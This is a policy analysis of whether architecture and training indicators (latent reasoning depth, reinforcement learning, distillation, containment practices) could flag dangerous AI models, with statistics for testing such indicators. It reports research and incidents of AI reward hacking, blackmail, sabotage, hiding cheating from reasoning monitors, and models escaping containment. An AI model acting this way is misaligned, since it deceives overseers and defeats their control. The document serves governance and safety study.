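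It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which would be a large change by the standards of ordinary transformers. But the improvement could also come from a base model with lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with such base models are better at reasoning without writing it out, and that some architectural changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that perplexity and unwritten reasoning are closely linked.

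Perplexity is the loss on a different scale, and loss falls as training runs get bigger, so bigger runs would reduce the need for written reasoning even if the architecture stayed the same. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would have to compare a looped model and an ordinary one with the same data, compute and perplexity, and test how often monitors catch each one misbehaving. Comparing Astra with earlier models would not isolate this effect because Astra differs from them in too many ways.

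Some of the institute's results concern problems that opaque depth doesn't measure. In one simulation, models tried to escape from a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. With the weakest protections, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The tested model was a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards, and it refused in 64% of all runs. Because the monitor never saw the reasoning, the result provides little evidence about whether the architecture hid any of it.

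The closest thing to a direct check of a latent design is *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026). DiffusionGemma, from Google DeepMind, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, passing activations as well as text from each round to the next. Sheffield and colleagues class this as high depth. But Engels, McDougall and colleagues conclude that the model keeps most of the transparency of an ordinary chain of thought, so for now it looks like a false positive for the depth measure. They warn that their finding may not hold for future models, especially after heavy reinforcement learning. Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that methods for interpreting activations will work as well in larger models.

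### Designs that might be evidence of low risk

Some researchers claim instead that a certain design makes a model safer. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain observations, another would use those theories to answer questions, and both would attach uncertainty estimates to their outputs. The system could help with research and check the actions of other AI agents.

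If a model really has no goals, there is less reason to worry that it will resist supervision. Someone could still use it to cause harm, which is the concern with ESM3, a model that doesn't plan or take actions. A non-agentic design is at best evidence about the risk of loss of control, so a regulator who exempted such models from all evaluations would miss the risk of misuse.

People can also turn a system that only answers questions into an agent without changing anything in the model's specification. A simple program could prompt the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed back the result and repeat. Bengio and colleagues might reply that a well-designed Scientist AI could refuse dangerous requests or warn about them, but someone would have to test how well that safeguard works.

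The label is also hard to apply because the architecture alone doesn't show whether a model is an agent. A developer can train the same transformer to predict text or to complete tasks on a computer. The proposal is a research direction that no one has demonstrated in a system as capable as today's leading models, so there is too little evidence to justify an exemption.

### What a specification can show

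A regulator could learn some of these facts from a developer's technical documents, but would need tests for the rest.

| Feature | What a specification shows | What needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Total and active parameters | What the model can do |
| Inputs and outputs | Types of data | How well the model handles each type |
| Several models together | Which models exchange data, and in what form | Their joint abilities |
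| Latent reasoning and recurrence | Opaque serial depth | Whether monitors still catch misbehaviour |
| Memory and learning after release | What the system stores, and whether its parameters change in use | How its behaviour changes over time |
| Non-agentic design | Training objective and access to tools | Whether the model pursues goals, alone or with added tools |

Even the facts in a specification can be hard to write into law. A ban on recurrence by name would be too broad, because it would cover Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that passes a running summary from one token to the next. Mamba's opaque depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's, because developers can compute the same result in parallel. A rule that only required text between steps would be too weak. A developer could train a model to translate its activations into long passages of text and back again,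 and the text would satisfy the rule without meaning anything to a reader. Sheffield and colleagues wrote their conditions partly to exclude this workaround.

The depth measure also has gaps. Sheffield and colleagues attribute the high score of one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to a flaw in their definition, because most of the model's depth comes from long chains of very small calculations. Models could also exchange parts of their stored activations, which would hide their communication but might increase the depth only slightly. A model with low depth might even learn to hide its reasoning through distillation, in which it is trained on the outputs of a model with high depth. Definitions that cover these cases will need frequent revision, so a legislature would probably do better to leave them to a technical body.

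These measures make sense mainly for general-purpose models. Protein models produce no written reasoning for monitors to read, so a deep or recurrent design does not reduce what monitors can see. Sheffield and colleagues recommend excluding specialised models.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that developers publish the depth of their models, including internal prototypes nearly as capable as the best released models, as a multiple of an open model's depth. They would also publish a policy on designs that allow more latent reasoning. Outside evaluators could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, which might make it possible to verify the depth figures without requiring developers to reveal their designs. Interviews are weaker evidence than an inspection, but they would protect trade secrets,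 which are probably the main obstacle to disclosure.

Testing for monitorability is more demanding. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether the text covers all of it. This takes few resources, but it doesn't account for a model that hides its reasoning strategically. Redwood Research therefore proposes stress tests in which a team prompts or fine-tunes a model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Developers already publish some results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators of how natural and faithful the reasoning is and how much it helps monitors, and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. Constantin reports that under the European code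 of practice for general-purpose models, developers report on monitorability to the AI Office.

Developers may also have a commercial reason to abandon readable reasoning. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that other designs might perform equally well at lower cost. Each company might then switch for fear of losing to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to keep their models monitorable. The strength of the rule needed to prevent this depends on the extra cost of keeping models monitorable, which IAPS calls the "monitorability tax".

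A rule could limit the architecture, require a minimum level of measured monitorability, or do both. In the forum discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* ("neuralese" is a nickname for latent reasoning), one participant argues for both, saying that limits on architecture would relieve some of the pressure on monitoring and give interpretability research more time. A hard limit on depth would need evidence that monitoring fails above a certain value, which nobody has produced. A duty to report depth, and to run stress tests when it rises sharply, could begin with existing evidence.

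## Evidence on training methods and the conduct of training

Some training indicators describe the method, such as reinforcement learning or distillation. Others describe the conduct of training, meaning how the developer handles rewards, access and supervision. Two companies could truthfully report the same method even if one checks its tasks for loopholes and trains offline while the other does neither. Several experiments link training to later misbehaviour, and in most of them the result depends at least as much on conduct as on method.

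### Agents that plan far ahead

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell proposed in *Science* in 2024 that governments regulate agents that plan over long periods, especially those trained by reinforcement learning. Their main recommendation is that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them, according to *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow.

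Cohen explained the proposal in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and rank them by how well it predicts they will serve a given goal over a long time horizon. The central example is a reinforcement learning agent that maximises its reward over a long period.

That definition gives no number of steps or days. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, the developer sets the horizon with a discount factor γ, which makes each reward count γ times as much as the same reward one step earlier. The horizon is then about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so a factor of 0.99 gives 100 steps and 0.9999 gives 10,000. Developers training language models often score a whole attempt at the end, so the horizon is roughly the length of the attempt. A developer could report either figure before training, but a regulator would still have to decide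 what horizon is too long.

The argument for a ban is that a very advanced reinforcement learning agent would be extremely good at maximising its reward, and that maximising expected reward means removing anything that might interrupt that reward, including people who could switch the agent off. In an earlier paper, Cohen and two co-authors set out the assumptions behind this argument. The agent must form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information whenever the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must also be unable to rule out that tampering with its reward signal would increase its reward, and be able to try this with little to lose. It must also have some way to escape human control that it can expect to succeed.

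Cohen thinks testing doesn't solve the problem. A test that gives an agent a real chance to escape is dangerous, and an agent that recognises a fake chance can behave well until its release. Researchers might trick agents in this way for years, and publish hundreds of papers on it, before an agent recognised the trick.

The proposal therefore judges a system by the resources used to train it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the rule that a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous capabilities. Regulators should not permit such a system if it is a long-term planning agent. Training compute is the only specific resource Cohen et al. suggest, and they don't say how much is enough. In the interview, Cohen said only that the safe level might be 10 to the "20 something" FLOP or perhaps "30 something",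 a range far too wide for a law.

Cohen accepts that such a rule would stop some harmless agents, because nobody can yet tell them apart from the dangerous ones. A false alarm is much more serious here than in a first filter, where it leads only to an evaluation. The proposal would also exempt systems that only imitate people, because such a system would act about as competently as a person, however much computing it used to choose its actions. But Cohen concedes that someone might retrain an imitator towards another goal and unlock abilities that imitation had hidden, so an exempt system might not stay harmless.

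The definition may also now cover nearly every leading model. In 2024 Cohen described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning has since become much more powerful. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero went from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model. It is debatable whether a model like this is "designed" to plan for the long term, and a developer who wanted to avoid the rule would presumably say that it is not.

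Osogami objects that training compute misses the planning ability an agent gains while it runs, for instance by searching many possible sequences of actions. Counting inference compute wouldn't work well either, since agents can store and reuse earlier results, share them with other agents, and keep learning while they work. Osogami would instead limit how long an agent may act without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T, and so extend the limit gradually. With this approach, regulators don't have to guess what amount of compute is dangerous, but they do have to assume that risk grows smoothly with the number of actions. Because the limit applies to use, they also can't rely on it to decide which training runs to supervise or protect from theft.

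According to Cohen, many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without finding fault with either step. But the first step has a gap. Training may teach an agent to seek reward wherever it can find it, or it may teach only the habits that happened to earn reward. In the second case, a powerful reinforcement learning agent would not necessarily have a reason to disable its overseers. Experiments on cheating give some evidence about what models learn.

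### When training rewards cheating

Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a set of isolated bugs, because large models can reason about how their developers evaluate them.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated situations, although they had not been rewarded for doing so. The researchers knew that the tasks allowed cheating. The models pretended to share their developer's aims, reasoned about harmful goals, and in one test tried to sabotage safety research 12% of the time.

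In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with an open model, Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that honest solutions failed and only cheating earned the reward. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat. Runs that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem by the end of training. Comparison runs used the same tasks with the loopholes closed.

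The researchers then measured broader misbehaviour in ten ways and averaged the results into a score from 0 to 1. Eight of the measures came from conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. The other two tested whether the model would use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system to monitor it, and whether it would frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role.

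| Training | Did the model learn to cheat? | Broader misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed | No | Low |
| Reinforcement learning with the loopholes open | Yes | Raised, at 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs |
| The same, with an instruction that cheating is acceptable here | Yes | About as low as in models that never cheated |
| Documents that approve of cheating, then reinforcement learning with the loopholes open | Yes, and faster | Highest, at 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs |

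An indicator that recorded only whether a developer had used reinforcement learning would put all four groups in the same category. The groups differed in how the training was conducted, specifically in whether anyone had closed the loopholes and what the model was told about using them. The instruction permitting their use probably works because the model then doesn't learn to think of itself as one that breaks rules.

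The documents in the last group were meant to have the same effect as the instruction. Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 of them, presenting reward hacking as a way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended that view in debate and approved of its own cheating. The treatment had succeeded by these measures, but the model ended up more misaligned than one that had received no treatment. The lowest misalignment score with the documents was higher than the highest without them. If the documents made no difference, a separation this complete would occur by chance in only one of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, which gives the reported p-value of 0.008.

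Under a rule that gives developers credit for a safety measure, a developer could report the documents truthfully, show good results from interviews with the model, and earn credit even though the documents had made the model worse. Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break a link the model had already learned between cheating and bad character. Documents that created a new link between cheating and a particular ethical view did steer what the model learned later.

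The remedy that worked may not be reliable either. Golechha and colleagues, who built the tests that Jose and Stastny adapted, found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models they tried. The experiments are also more extreme than commercial training, which rewards honest solutions most of the time and from which developers try to remove loopholes. Nobody has published a curve relating the share of cheating in training to the amount of misbehaviour afterwards, and a regulator would need one to set a threshold.

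### Penalties that hide the evidence

Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can make its cheating harder to detect. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in March 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. A monitor model that read its reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. The team then subtracted reward whenever the reasoning looked suspicious. With strong enough training of this kind, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to, so the monitor reading its reasoning missed most of the cheating.

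Whether a developer penalises reasoning is a yes-or-no fact, so it is easier to report than most facts about training. It is also specific, since a developer can use reinforcement learning without penalising reasoning. The answer helps show how far outsiders can trust a monitor when it finds no problems, much as opaque serial depth does for architecture, but it doesn't show how much a model cheats. If the answer is yes, a regulator could reasonably give that monitor's results less weight and ask for other tests.

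Even an honest "no" leaves some uncertainty. When Anthropic tested new monitors on a case in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems, the monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the attack. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

### Narrow training and inherited traits

Fine-tuning can cause broad misbehaviour without reinforcement learning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or deceptive answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the user in the examples asked for the same flawed code for a security class, the effect disappeared.

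Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses a negligible share of a large model's training compute, so it would not trigger the European test for modified models. A list of forbidden training data wouldn't work much better, because the two sets of examples contained the same code and differed only in the reason for writing it. According to Jose and Stastny, later researchers also produced broad misalignment with quite different material, including examples of aesthetic preferences.

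Distillation can pass on traits that don't appear in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain number and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student then chose the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. When the teacher was misaligned, training on its numbers also made the student misaligned, though less strongly. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models.

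Distillation also passes on more ordinary contamination. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) set arithmetic puzzles in which a model could find the right answer or tamper with the program that checked it. They verified the arithmetic separately, so they knew exactly how often each model cheated. When as little as 1% of the examples in the distillation data showed cheating, the student model learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning brought this behaviour out and spread it to other kinds of task.

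A developer who inspects the data may therefore find nothing wrong with it. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that harmful training data can pass safety screening. For a distilled model, the most useful facts are which teacher it had, whether the two share a base model, and how the teacher behaves, none of which requires judging millions of separate examples.

### Training that reduces misbehaviour

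Some training makes models behave better, which makes it harder to treat a training method as a sign of danger. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas. It attributes most of these choices to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the dilemmas the model used tools and acted on its own.

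Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled tests for misbehaviour and in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1%. A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, achieved as much with a twenty-eighth of the text.

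Training on the dataset of advice also produced better results on a broader assessment, which matters more than the score on the original tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone in them. Yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which had different safety training. A regulator who asked only how much safety training each model had received could easily rank their safety in the wrong order.

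In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave admirably. The model's rate of blackmail dropped from 65% to 19%. With a smaller model, the benefits of such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning, whereas Jose and Stastny found that their documents backfired. The two results are compatible, because the reinforcement learning at Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour and Jose and Stastny's rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged cheating.

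In preliminary work at Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on texts that merely discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could raise or lower the amount of cheating, depending on their content. Better training has not eliminated the wider problem. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

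Whether safety training covered the kind of work a model will do is a more promising indicator than the amount of safety training. It would have identified the gap in Claude 4's training, which taught good behaviour almost entirely through conversation even though the model would use tools. The developer would know before release whether the training covered the model's intended work, and an outsider could check this against the training records without judging the developer's philosophy of alignment. So far, the evidence comes mainly from one company's models.

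### Distillation as an indicator

A distilled model can be much more capable than its training compute would suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If that ratio held for a modern teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the student would need only 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold for systemic risk. The ratio may be quite different for today's models.

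Adding the teacher's compute to the student's would overcorrect, because the sum doesn't reflect how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired. A student that learned only to summarise emails would appear as advanced as one that learned everything the teacher could do. A company that distilled ten small models from one large teacher would also have to count the teacher's compute ten times.

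Distillation is also becoming standard practice. Companies distil smaller models from their largest ones because smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Meta did this for the small and medium versions of Llama 4. Like reinforcement learning for reasoning, distillation therefore does little to distinguish dangerous models from the rest, even if it contributes to danger.

Suppose 10 of 100 leading models are dangerous, and developers used distillation for 9 of those 10 and for 72 of the other 90. Flagging every distilled model would select 81 models, of which 11% are dangerous, barely better than the 10% expected from picking at random. Now suppose a rarer feature appears in 5 of the dangerous models and 4 of the others. Flagging it would select nine models, more than half of them dangerous. It would miss half the dangerous models, so it couldn't replace compute as an indicator, but it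 could be a useful addition. Nobody has measured the real numbers for any training method.

Details about the teacher model would therefore be more informative than the mere fact that a developer used distillation. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, distinguished distilled models by whether the teacher was itself a covered model. A regulator could also ask whether the teacher had known problems, since the student model may inherit them.

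### AI-led research as an indicator

Developers increasingly let AI systems do research on AI. The main worry is that if models design better training methods, capabilities could grow faster than evaluators and regulators can respond. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon all list AI-driven improvement among the risks in their safety policies. Google DeepMind's policy covers models that could speed up AI progress and, through misuse, lead to powerful new models that are unsafe or in the wrong hands. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test models for the relevant abilities.

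Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Another company might define "led" differently and report half or twice that share for the same work.

Even an accurate figure would describe a company, not a model. If Claude led a quarter of Anthropic's research in a given month, the figure would be the same for the most powerful model then in development and for a small, cheap one, so it couldn't help a regulator choose between them. It would fit better into a law that covers developers, such as one using the spending threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose. A rapid rise in the figure could then trigger closer supervision of the whole company.

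Disclosure is a more modest first step than the ban on self-improving AI that some members of Congress want. IFP, an American think tank, asks companies to publish information about trends and risks in automated AI research. It also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose how they manage those risks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* recommends that governments monitor algorithmic innovation, along with data and inference compute, as pre-training becomes less informative.

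Human supervision of AI-led work would be a more direct indicator of risk than the overall share of work that AI leads. If an AI system proposes a hundred experiments and a person reviews each one, people remain in control. A system that changes its successor's rewards without review could introduce the kind of loophole that led to broad misbehaviour in the coding experiments, even if it did only 1% of the company's research.

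### OpenAI's pauses and containment

OpenAI twice interrupted the training of its most advanced models in 2026. On 18 August it announced that it had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during an internal test of its hacking skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to that incident, which involved the AI company Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. The company tightened its restrictions on network access. It also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

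A month later, on 20 September, another model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the internal research model found a gap in the environment's filtering of internet addresses and that a kill switch failed. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the model used the gap to reach a public chatbot and that OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. The pause lasted until 1 October.

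OpenAI then removed all live internet access from its frontier training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation, with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack these barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. In November OpenAI added that a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also now pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

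These measures are fairly easy to state as conditions. A regulator could ask whether a training environment has live internet access, how long a halt takes and who must approve wider use, and a developer can answer before a run begins. However, those answers describe what the developer plans, which may differ from what happens during the run. The September model was in an environment that was supposed to restrict its access, and a developer completing a form beforehand would have reported that restriction.

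### A model's risk or a developer's care

Training a model offline makes an accident during development less likely, but it doesn't make the finished model less capable. Two identical models would be equally dangerous when customers used them, even if one was trained in a sealed environment and the other with a careless connection to the internet.

Incidents at Anthropic help to separate the two. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had worked.

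The open connection is only part of the explanation, because models differed in how they used it. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of the self-serving reasoning behind its behaviour and found no single cause. Such reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but didn't become more common as training went on. More training on good behaviour reduced it.

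The chance of such an incident is roughly a product of two factors:

P(incident) = P(unintended access) × P(harmful action, given access)

If isolation fails in one test run in 1,000 and the model then acts harmfully 80% of the time, there will be about 8 incidents in 10,000 runs. Using a model that acts harmfully 30% of the time reduces this to 3. Keeping the worse model but making isolation ten times more reliable reduces it to 0.8. During development, how reliably the developer isolates the model can therefore matter more than how the model tends to behave when isolation fails. After release, the rate of isolation failures depends on how customers set up the model rather than on the developer's containment.

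The rewards used in training, by contrast, affect the second factor, and their effects remain in the model after release. Whether training rewarded cheating, whether the developer penalised suspicious reasoning and what a distilled model's teacher was like all affect the risk of the finished model. These facts are better candidates for indicators that trigger an evaluation. Requirements on internet access, halt times and staff reviews fit more naturally as duties for every developer that a law already covers.

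Using incidents or pauses as indicators would also reward the wrong behaviour. Anthropic found three of its cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth when it looked at records that the search had missed. It then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. A company that never looked would report no incidents, so an incident count is informative only together with a description of the search that produced it. A pause shows both that something went wrong and that the company was willing to stop. If a pause brought heavier regulation, the next company might fix the problem quietly while training continued.

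Outsiders will also find conduct harder to verify than compute. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating Anthropic's four incidents with wide access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement is for eight weeks and covers incidents from seven test runs, all using tests built by the same outside contractor. A regulator could not examine every training run this closely, so it would have to rely on developers' records and occasional inspections.

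## How an indicator could be tested and checked before it enters law

Before lawmakers rely on a new indicator, they need to know whether it predicts danger and whether anyone outside the company can check it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both as open research questions. The first is whether any measure identifies the systems that need regulation more precisely than training compute does. The second is how an outsider could verify whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset. Since then, researchers have made more progress on verification than on prediction.

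### What the indicator should predict

To test an indicator, researchers need a separate judgement of which models are dangerous. Capability evaluations are the most practical basis for that judgement, because researchers can run them on finished models before any harm occurs. Their main weakness is that test scores are an imperfect guide to real harm. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of the field that is largely about this problem.

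Existing evaluations are a poor sample for testing an indicator. Epoch AI found reported tests of dangerous capabilities for only 2.3% of recent biological AI models, and developers presumably test the models that already look risky. In a study limited to those models, almost any indicator would appear to miss few dangerous models, because nobody would have tested the rest. Researchers therefore have to evaluate some models that the indicator does not flag, ideally chosen at random.

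Expert hazard scores, such as those in the Global Risk Index, cover more models at lower cost, but the experts may already take the indicator into account when they score a model. If a panel rates a model as hazardous partly because it was trained on viral data, a study that finds a link between viral data and hazard has only measured the panel's beliefs. Hiding the training data from the raters would help, although they would still recognise the best-known models.

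Incidents are the outcome closest to actual harm, but they are rare, and they depend on who uses a model as well as on how the developer made it. According to Reuel and colleagues, the incident databases of the OECD and the Partnership on AI rely on public sources, so they probably contain only some of the incidents. They also omit details about the model and its safeguards, so a researcher could rarely trace an entry to a training method. For now, capability evaluations are probably the best main outcome, with hazard scores as a check on whether the result depends on one particular test.

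### False alarms when danger is rare

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 models, of which 10 are hazardous. An indicator flags 90% of the hazardous models (a sensitivity of 90%) and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones (a specificity of 90%). It therefore flags 9 hazardous models and 99 harmless ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or about 8%, are correct.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

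Here s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the share of all models that are hazardous. The result is low mainly because p is only 1%. If 100 of the 1,000 models were hazardous, half of the same indicator's flags would be right.

Adding a second indicator of equal quality can reduce false alarms. The table assumes that the two indicators' errors are independent, both among hazardous models and among harmless ones.

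| Rule | Hazardous models flagged, of 10 | Harmless models flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| Both indicators required | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |
| Either indicator sufficient | 9.9 | 188.1 | 5% |

Requiring both indicators raises the share of correct flags to 45% but misses about 2 of the 10 hazardous models instead of 1. The better choice depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to an evaluation, the single indicator requires 90 more evaluations and finds about one more hazardous model, which could be well worth the extra work. If it leads to a ban or an expensive licence, the single indicator would impose that on 99 harmless models, which would be hard to defend.

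The errors of real indicators are seldom independent. Developers who use a lot of compute usually train on a lot of data too, so the two indicators would often flag the same harmless models. If the second indicator also flags half of the first one's 99 false alarms, rather than the tenth expected under independence, the stricter rule flags about 50 harmless models and only 14% of its flags are correct. A regulator choosing a pair of indicators should therefore look for two that fail on different models, even if neither is the best on its own.

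### How many hazardous models a study needs

Even a perfect result in a small study is weak evidence. An indicator with sensitivity s flags all of 10 hazardous models with probability s^10. The lowest sensitivity that is still compatible with such a result, at a one-sided confidence level of 95%, is:

s = 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.74

If an indicator catches all 10 hazardous models in a test, that shows only that its sensitivity is at least about 74%, so it could still miss about a quarter of hazardous models.

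To show that it has a sensitivity of at least 90%, an indicator must catch all 29 hazardous models in a test of 29. If it misses one, the test must include 46 hazardous models, and the indicator must catch the other 45. Showing a sensitivity of at least 95% takes 59 models without a miss, and showing at least 99% takes 299. The 99% level matters most for an indicator that exempts models from evaluation, because hardly any mistakes are acceptable there.

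If one model in 100 is hazardous, researchers would have to evaluate about 2,900 models to find 29. Epoch AI's inventory of biological models lists nearly 1,200 released over about 17 months, and at that rate 2,900 would take about three and a half years to appear. Many of them would also share much of their training, as the 58 models in the inventory that build on ESM-2 do, so they would provide less information than the same number of unrelated models.

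Researchers can estimate an indicator's sensitivity, the share of hazardous models it flags, with less work if they test it on models that are likely to be hazardous, as medical researchers recruit patients who already have a disease. This works as long as they don't use the indicator itself to choose the models. Such a sample can't show how common hazardous models are, so researchers need a separate random sample to estimate the share of flagged models that are hazardous.

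Testing a random sample of unflagged models can also miss hazardous ones. In the example, a single indicator leaves 892 models unflagged. If a regulator tested 300 of them at random and found no hazardous ones, the 892 could still include as many as seven, in which case the indicator would have caught only 9 of 16. Specificity is much easier to measure because harmless models are plentiful.

### Training runs built to answer the question

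Researchers could separate the effects of data, architecture and training method with a factorial experiment, in which they train a model for every combination of these factors. For example, they could train models with and without a class of data, with an ordinary or a looped transformer, and with and without reinforcement learning, which gives eight combinations. Training each combination three times from different random starting points would show how much results vary by chance, and would take 24 runs in total.

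Every run should use the same amount of compute, so that scale can't explain the differences in results. The protein-model study by Maiwald and colleagues is a good starting point, but it varied only the data and the size, with one architecture and one run for each model. A factorial design would also reveal interactions. Suppose a dataset raises a test score by 5 points in an ordinary transformer and by 15 points in a looped one. Testing only the ordinary transformer would badly underestimate how much the data matters in the looped one.

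At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, renting chips for a run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $700, so 24 runs would cost about $17,000. At 10^23 FLOP, 24 runs would cost about $1.7 million. A government institute could afford that, but each run would use only a hundredth of the compute at the European threshold for systemic risk. So researchers would have to repeat the experiment at several sizes and judge whether the effects grow, shrink or stay the same. They should also use harmless stand-ins for dangerous subjects where they can, as Rathi and Radford did with medical knowledge, so that the experiment doesn't create the hazard it is meant to measure.

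Reuel and colleagues call for a better understanding of how pre-training data affects a model's behaviour. They note that one promising way to trace behaviour to data requires training several versions of a model on different parts of the dataset, which would probably be impractical for the largest models. Bloomfield and colleagues say that systematic tests of models trained with and without particular datasets would help check the data levels they propose. Functional data would be the most useful kind to test first.

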